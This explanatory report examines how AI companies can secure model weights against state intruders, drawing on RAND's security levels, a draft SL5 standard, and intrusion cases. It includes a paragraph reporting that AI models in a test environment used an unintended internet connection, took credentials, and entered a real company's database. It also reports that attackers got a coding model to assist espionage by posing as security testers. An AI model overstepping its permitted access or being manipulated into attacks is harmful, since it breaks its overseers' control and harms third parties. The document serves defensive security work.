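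MITRE was one of more than 1,700 organizations that hackers entered through Ivanti appliances that January. The hackers may have wanted only its research network, or that may have been the only network the flaw exposed.

In the Singapore case, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* reports no evidence that customer data was stolen. This finding is more relevant than the assurance that services kept running, which matters only if the group wanted to disrupt them, as Volt Typhoon apparently would in a crisis. Spies in a telephone network usually want calls and customer records, and an outage would reveal the operation.

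### How much the victims could see

Cloudflare examined 4,893 systems, but its logs didn't show whether the 76 repositories had left its server, so it treated them as stolen. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection and replaced it even though they found nothing.

TeamViewer closed its main investigation after eight days. It had Microsoft's help and saw no further suspicious activity in the week after it blocked the attack. But eight days is early to be confident about this group, because a patient intruder can stay inactive for a week, and Microsoft's first findings about the group were out of date within two months.

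In two other cases, the hackers had tampered with the systems that defenders would normally check. COATHANGER intercepts the system calls that would reveal it, and it survives restarts and firmware updates, so evidence that the hackers stayed on the Dutch research network has to come from machines other than the firewall. At MITRE, the hackers' virtual machines were missing from vCenter's inventory. Crumpton and Clancy explain that defenders can find such machines by comparing the list of registered machines with what each physical host is running. MITRE concluded that its corporate network was not compromised. Help from CrowdStrike and law enforcement makes that conclusion more credible, but MITRE hasn't published the evidence for it.

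Singapore's officials have expressed different levels of certainty. Minister Josephine Teo told the defenders in February 2026 that they had limited the attackers' activities "for now" (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in its release on AI-driven threats, refers to an "attempted" intrusion that the operation successfully contained. Teo's wording fits the evidence better, since the group got into parts of the operators' networks and used rootkits to hide there.

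### What more time might have allowed

Most of these operations were short or took place while defenders were pursuing the intruders, and an OC4 team could keep going for longer. Cloudflare's barriers stopped the intruder's first attempts to enter the global network, but with more time the intruder could have studied the stolen code and tickets for another way in. To guard against that, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. The work occupied much of its technical staff for about six weeks, until January 5.

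At TeamViewer, the intruder could have tried to crack the encrypted passwords offline. If an employee had used the same password for the office and the product, separate accounts would have helped only if the product also required a second login factor. The company says it dealt with this risk by strengthening employee logins.

The MITRE intrusion is the best evidence that separation can last, because the hackers had three months and control of the layer beneath the research network. But there is no record of any attempt on the corporate network, so there is no way to know whether they tried to reach it.

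Expelling an intruder from one victim doesn't end a campaign. Months after publishing the technical details of COATHANGER, the Dutch agencies still thought the hackers might have access to the systems of a significant number of victims.

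## What this means for securing model weights

After state intrusions, TeamViewer could rebuild its office network and Cloudflare could replace its credentials. An AI company can't undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can keep the copy and run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Delaying or detecting an intruder therefore helps only if the defenders act before the intruder gets a copy out.

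RAND's 2024 study lists the minimum measures it estimates a company would need to reach each security level. SL3 is meant to withstand crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 standard state operations, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND based these lists, which it calls benchmarks, on published sources and interviews with about 30 experts. The benchmarks are informed opinion, and nobody has measured how often companies that follow them prevent the theft of their weights.

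### Where the two controls sit in RAND's benchmarks

RAND's summary of the benchmarks doesn't list tiered administration by name. The nearest entry is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. RAND places it in SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, and includes it in every higher level. This fits one of the few points the experts overwhelmingly agreed on, that the stronger measures depend on well-built basic infrastructure.

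The "dedicated devices" that SL3 requires are the machines that store the weights or the encryption keys that protect them, not administrators' workstations. They may not run less secure applications or serve other organizations. SL4 comes closest to requiring dedicated workstations. Every device with sensitive access must run a system, such as a Chromebook's, that has far less to attack than an ordinary computer's, and may run only approved programs. RAND adds that such a device generates less routine activity, so the security team can investigate anything unexpected.

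| Level | Who and what may reach the weights | What may leave | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Approved people, through interfaces that make copying difficult | Limits on some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size per year | Two |
| SL4 | The same, from stripped-down and verified devices | Hardware limits on all connections, for example 5% per year in total | Four |
| SL5 | Nobody alone, and outside production only on a completely isolated network | At most 50 gigabytes per month from that network, by any means | Eight |

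An AI company that had only complete tiering and dedicated workstations would not meet SL3. That level also calls for an insider-threat program, a security team of at least two dozen people, and tests by an elite outside team that has the system's code and an employee's login. CISA's red teams started with less knowledge than that and took over all five organizations they tested.

### How far the experts disagree

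RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3 and disagreed about what is even possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, the kind a leading state mounts for its highest priorities.

The public cases count somewhat against the optimists. Storm-0558 obtained a signing key from Microsoft, which has far more security staff than SL3 requires, although nobody has shown that Microsoft met SL3's other requirements. The pessimists' claim is harder to test. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and failed attempts are probably even less visible. RAND leans toward the pessimists on one point, having judged in 2024 that it was infeasible to defend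 an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice.

Experts disagreed most about measures that slow down research. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND's SL3 benchmark falls between these views, allowing up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

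The experts agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which ones provide most of the protection. An AI company can't use the benchmarks to work out how much protection it would lose by leaving out dedicated workstations for its administrators.

### From who may administer to what can leave

Tiering and dedicated workstations restrict who may administer a system and from where. An intruder who gets past them, with a forged login or through an overlooked management system, can copy any file an administrator can. The higher benchmarks also limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, regardless of who is logged in.

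Limiting how much data can leave is practical because the weights are large. RAND put frontier models in 2024 at a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, while a model's answers to users are mostly short text. In one of RAND's SL3 examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte of results a month, and at most 50 accounts can do so. An intruder would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy a one-terabyte model with one stolen account, and 20 months with all 50.

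An intruder who controls tier zero may not need to wait. If the allowance is a setting on a server, whoever administers that server can raise it. SL3's output limits therefore still rely on good tiering. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit, for example with low-bandwidth cables. An intruder can't raise that limit with a domain administrator's login, and would need physical access or help from someone who has it.

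The next table shows how long an intruder would need under each of RAND's example limits, using the full allowance without interruption.

| Limit on output | Time to copy a one-terabyte model | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the weights' size per year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% per year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |

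The last column matters because a thief may not need the full model. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, and part of a model may retain dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

The SL5 figure looks the loosest, but it covers every drive and printed page as well as network traffic, and several people must approve each removal. SL5 also includes SL4's limit on continuous connections. But a fixed gigabyte limit protects a small model much less than a large one. Stealing a ten-terabyte model under the same limit would take almost 17 years.

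The experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

Output limits also don't protect small secrets. Suppose an intruder can send only 1,000 bits per second out of a protected room. Sending a terabyte would take about 250 years, but sending the 256-bit key that encrypts the weights would take about a quarter of a second. If the intruder already has an encrypted copy, from a backup or a stolen drive, the key is all they need to decrypt it. A description of the model's design is also small, and RAND notes that an engineer could take it out by memorizing it.

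Every copy of the weights needs the same limit. RAND warns about forgotten copies, such as files saved partway through training or a researcher's temporary duplicate. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 got the signing key it used from material that had ended up outside a protected environment.

### The draft SL5 standard

The fullest public design for the top level is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. In the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an OC5 attacker. They also expect the most valuable models to automate AI research inside the company, which makes it more acceptable to cut those models off from the internet.

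The design has two levels of isolation. The company's SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, though it may link several sites through encrypted lines. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the systems that must read them directly to train, run or study the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

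Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers can't open an interactive coding session there, so they can't try out commands on the weights. They develop programs outside the enclave and submit them for testing and signing. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself also run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

This rule greatly limits what an intruder could do from a hijacked administrator's workstation. In CISA's 2022 test of a mature organization, the red team planned to use an administrator's open session to reach a sensitive system. An enclave with no interactive coding environment would give such an intruder far fewer options, although they could still try to get malicious code approved.

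The draft therefore also requires two people to authorize critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two so that neither can act alone.

An attacker could still take over both people's computers. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses a version of this problem by requiring a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect. Without the delay, an intruder who controls several employees' devices could propose and approve a change while those employees are asleep.

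The last barrier in the draft is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave. It is meant to prevent theft even when every other measure has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. They do not specify the limit, because it depends on the model's size and on how long the company wants a theft to take.

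The draft also limits what administrators can do with the machines they manage. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read its memory. The draft requires AI chips that prevent the host computer from reading their memory, even with full administrator rights. Someone who took over tier zero could then shut the server down but would not automatically be able to read the weights.

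Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. An intruder could also combine many harmless operations into a harmful one. RAND gives the example of a program that reads out a single weight, which someone could run repeatedly until it has returned them all.

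The draft contains little about administrators' workstations because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most other controls to existing high-security standards. The limited coverage therefore doesn't imply a judgment that such workstations are useless. The contributors thanked in the draft include Rob Joyce, who described network administrators' logins as a prime target when he was head of the NSA's hacking unit.

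Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against such an attacker. If companies have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, they may be unable to train one model across several sites.

### How separate the layers are

RAND defines an independent layer as one that should stay secure even if every other layer has completely failed. In tests, the failure of any one layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

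Tiered administration and dedicated workstations probably don't count as two layers under that definition. The domain controller enforces the rule about which accounts may log on from which machines, so an intruder who takes over the controller can cancel the rule for both defenses. A single management server also often installs software on the workstations, and CISA's testers used such servers to reach administrators' workstations at two organizations.

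Suppose each of four layers fails 20% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail together is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If there is also a 5% chance that an intruder takes over something all four depend on, such as a management system, the chance of total failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%, roughly 32 times as high.

| Layers | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with a 5% shared cause |
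|---|---|---|
| Two (SL3) | 4% | 8.8% |
| Four (SL4) | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| Eight (SL5) | 0.0003% | 5.0% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Once a company has four layers, adding four more barely helps if all of them share a weakness. Halving the shared risk to 2.5% would reduce the chance of total failure to about 2.7%, much lower than with eight layers and the original shared risk.

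For an AI company, the most useful result of a tiering project may therefore be the list of hidden tier zero systems, because each one could cause several layers of defense to fail together. The company can then check whether the same update service, cloud login or contractor can control layers that it counted as separate.

The draft standard applies this reasoning to the encrypted lines between sites. Traffic on each line must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two", so a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose the traffic. Few companies could do the same for their whole identity system, because running two systems would double the administration and create new opportunities for mistakes.

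### What repeated attempts do to the odds

RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the combined chance is higher if many operations are likely to occur. For example, if each operation had a 5% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Twenty attempts is a modest number for an important target. Under RAND's definition, each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though it would divide them among many targets. To keep the chance that any of 20 attempts succeeds below 5%, a company would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.26%. Four layers with the failure rates above would achieve that if they were independent, but not if they had the shared weakness.

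The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If every attempt relies on the same route, and the company has closed it, trying again won't work. The defenders may also learn from a failed attempt and become harder to attack. But the attacker learns too, and may switch methods, as Storm-0558 did when it lost its key. The true chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds could be well below 64%, but it will usually be higher than the chance for a single attempt.

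One failed red-team attack doesn't show that a company's weights are safe. Even a system that stops 95% of such attacks would probably lose its weights to a state that tried 20 different approaches.

### What OC5 can add against a complete deployment

Even if an AI company has complete tiering and its administrators use only dedicated workstations, an OC5 team can still attack what those workstations depend on, or the people who use them. RAND lists eight methods that are probably out of reach for attackers at OC3 and below but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

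Isolating a network is the strongest defense against remote attacks, but states have broken into isolated networks many times. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which counted 17 sets of malware over 15 years that used USB devices to reach such networks. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the device, and many operated for years before anyone found them.

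A workstation without email or web access still needs software updates, and on an isolated network someone may bring them in on a drive. Almost half of the programs ESET studied could also receive commands and send back results, so the same drive could carry data out. RAND's SL5 benchmark accordingly limits the capacity of each approved storage device to a hundredth of the weights' size.

An attacker can also manipulate staff into opening a connection. RAND describes how an attacker could disrupt an important service on the isolated network, expecting engineers under pressure to plug in outside equipment to repair it. SL5 forbids such connections even during a critical failure, so the company must accept a longer outage.

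A network that its owners consider isolated can have a connection nobody intended. Many secret government networks run automatic tests for this, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. AI companies have had a similar problem. GovTech reports that a misconfiguration left an internet connection open in an outside company's test environment, although the AI models there had been told they had none. Three of Anthropic's models used the connection. In one case, a model obtained credentials, got into a real company's database, and continued after recognizing that the system was real.

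That incident involved no state and no theft of weights, but it is relevant to the draft standard, which treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. The current version has no measures specifically for such models, because most of the defenses against states also apply to them. Under SL4, software in the protected area constantly tries to reach the internet, so that the security team finds accidental connections through its own testing.

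**Attacks on security companies.** Attackers have also succeeded against people who know the risks well. In Operation Triangulation, they put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. A dedicated workstation doesn't protect its user's phone, which may pick up conversations or receive login codes. An attacker who compromises a phone would still need to do more to control the company's administrative systems. RAND's SL4 benchmark bans phones near the weights, and the draft standard bans all wireless devices from areas connected to the weights.

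The breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier. Mandatory dedicated workstations are designed to prevent this kind of attack, which an ordinary criminal could have carried out. The Kaspersky case is better evidence of what attackers can still do after a company has taken such precautions.

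An OC5 operation can also use physical access and human agents. RAND's examples include a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. A state can also bribe or threaten an administrator, or get its own candidate hired as one. That administrator would then take the weights out using an approved account and machine, unless the company requires a second person to approve the transfer or limits what can leave.

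### When intrusion labor gets cheap

People usually argue for tiering and dedicated workstations because they make attacks harder. Much of that difficulty is labor, because someone has to search for a path the defenders overlooked, test stolen logins and read what they find. If AI does this work cheaply, controls that mainly add labor will deter fewer attackers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early example. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group had got the model to help by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses.

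Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen logins to move further and which data to take.

Inside the networks, the AI collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each login could access. Microsoft's 2014 white paper described the same kind of search through a network, but here the AI did most of it. The tools were mostly free and widely available. Anthropic doesn't describe how the victims separated their administrators' accounts, so their grade is unknown.

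As a rough estimate, if people do only 10% to 20% of the work and their time is the only constraint, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a fivefold increase from 20 attempts to 100 would raise the chance of at least one success from 64% to more than 99%.

This probably overstates the effect. Anthropic could see only the work done with its own model, and its estimated percentages leave out the time the group spent building its system. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. But that was in September 2025, and a year later Storm-0940's AI agents gained privileged access to some targets within hours.

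Cheaper labor affects some defenses much more than others:

| Defense | Effect of cheap AI labor on it |
|---|---|
| Tiering with a few overlooked paths | Much weaker, because a thorough search costs little |
| Complete tiering | Mostly unchanged, since a path that doesn't exist can't be found, but attackers can test more software for flaws |
| Alerts about unusual logins | More failed attempts to notice, but less time to react |
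| Approval by a second person | Somewhat weaker, because deceiving or hacking two people costs less |
| Hardware limit on output | Unchanged, unless the attacker gains physical access |

A state that already has skilled hackers gains mainly the ability to pursue more targets. Smaller groups may gain more. Anthropic expects less experienced and poorly funded attackers to become capable of large operations like this one. That would make RAND's classes harder to use, because they describe attackers partly by staff and budget. A group of ten might then be able to do some of the work that RAND expects of 100 people.

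Anthropic noticed the campaign because the hackers were its customers, and it closed their accounts. It could not have seen the same work if a state had run a model on its own computers.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into the internal systems of Anthropic, one of the companies whose weights a state would most want. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under a program that lets outsiders look for flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

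Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems but said it never got to the weights, source code or customers' conversations. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the company told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day.

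Cathedral presents the test as a warning about the defenses of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Both have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has to reassure customers. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft for the Washington Post, thought the researchers had found significant problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Stamos considers outside software connected to a company's systems a difficult problem for every company but thinks Anthropic could have managed it better.

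The case's grade for protecting the weights is unknown. No attempt by Cathedral to get from the business systems to the machines that store the weights has become public, and a test under these rules should stop well before such an attempt. The separation between the business systems and those machines may be excellent, or the testers may never have reached it.

Tier zero lists often omit this kind of software. If the IT system could install programs on engineers' computers or reset their logins, an intruder could have used it to control machines much closer to the weights. Neither side has named the products or described what an intruder could have changed with them. A state in Cathedral's position would have had no reason to report what it found, and could have used the stolen messages to learn who works on the models and how to deceive those people.

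Those messages may also have been valuable in themselves. Research ideas take up far less data than weights, so a limit on how much data can leave doesn't protect them. The draft standard covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and a company that discusses such work in an ordinary chat service puts it outside any enclave.

### What AI companies say about their own security

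In 2024, RAND noted that several AI companies had published policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that tie the security a model requires to its abilities. The policies often named the attackers a company should be able to withstand but did not yet contain concrete plans for withstanding them. RAND offered its security levels partly to fill that gap.

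Anthropic's statement about Cathedral describes the outcome of one test and doesn't claim a RAND level. The SL5 draft better shows how far the industry has to go. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, which implies that they can't do so now. The draft lists Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief among its contributors, but cautions that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

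A broader group of specialists reached a similar view. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do. The researchers write that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. The participants ranked a national policy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI first in importance. Computing that protects data while a chip is using it came fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights came eighth.

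Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security tests to AI developers, and several of their recommendations would expand its market. This potential bias is less of a concern for the two hardware priorities, because RAND's experts had already agreed in 2024 that protected computing was valuable. Both priorities would keep the weights unreadable to the people who run the machines, so an administrator's stolen login would no longer be enough to copy them.
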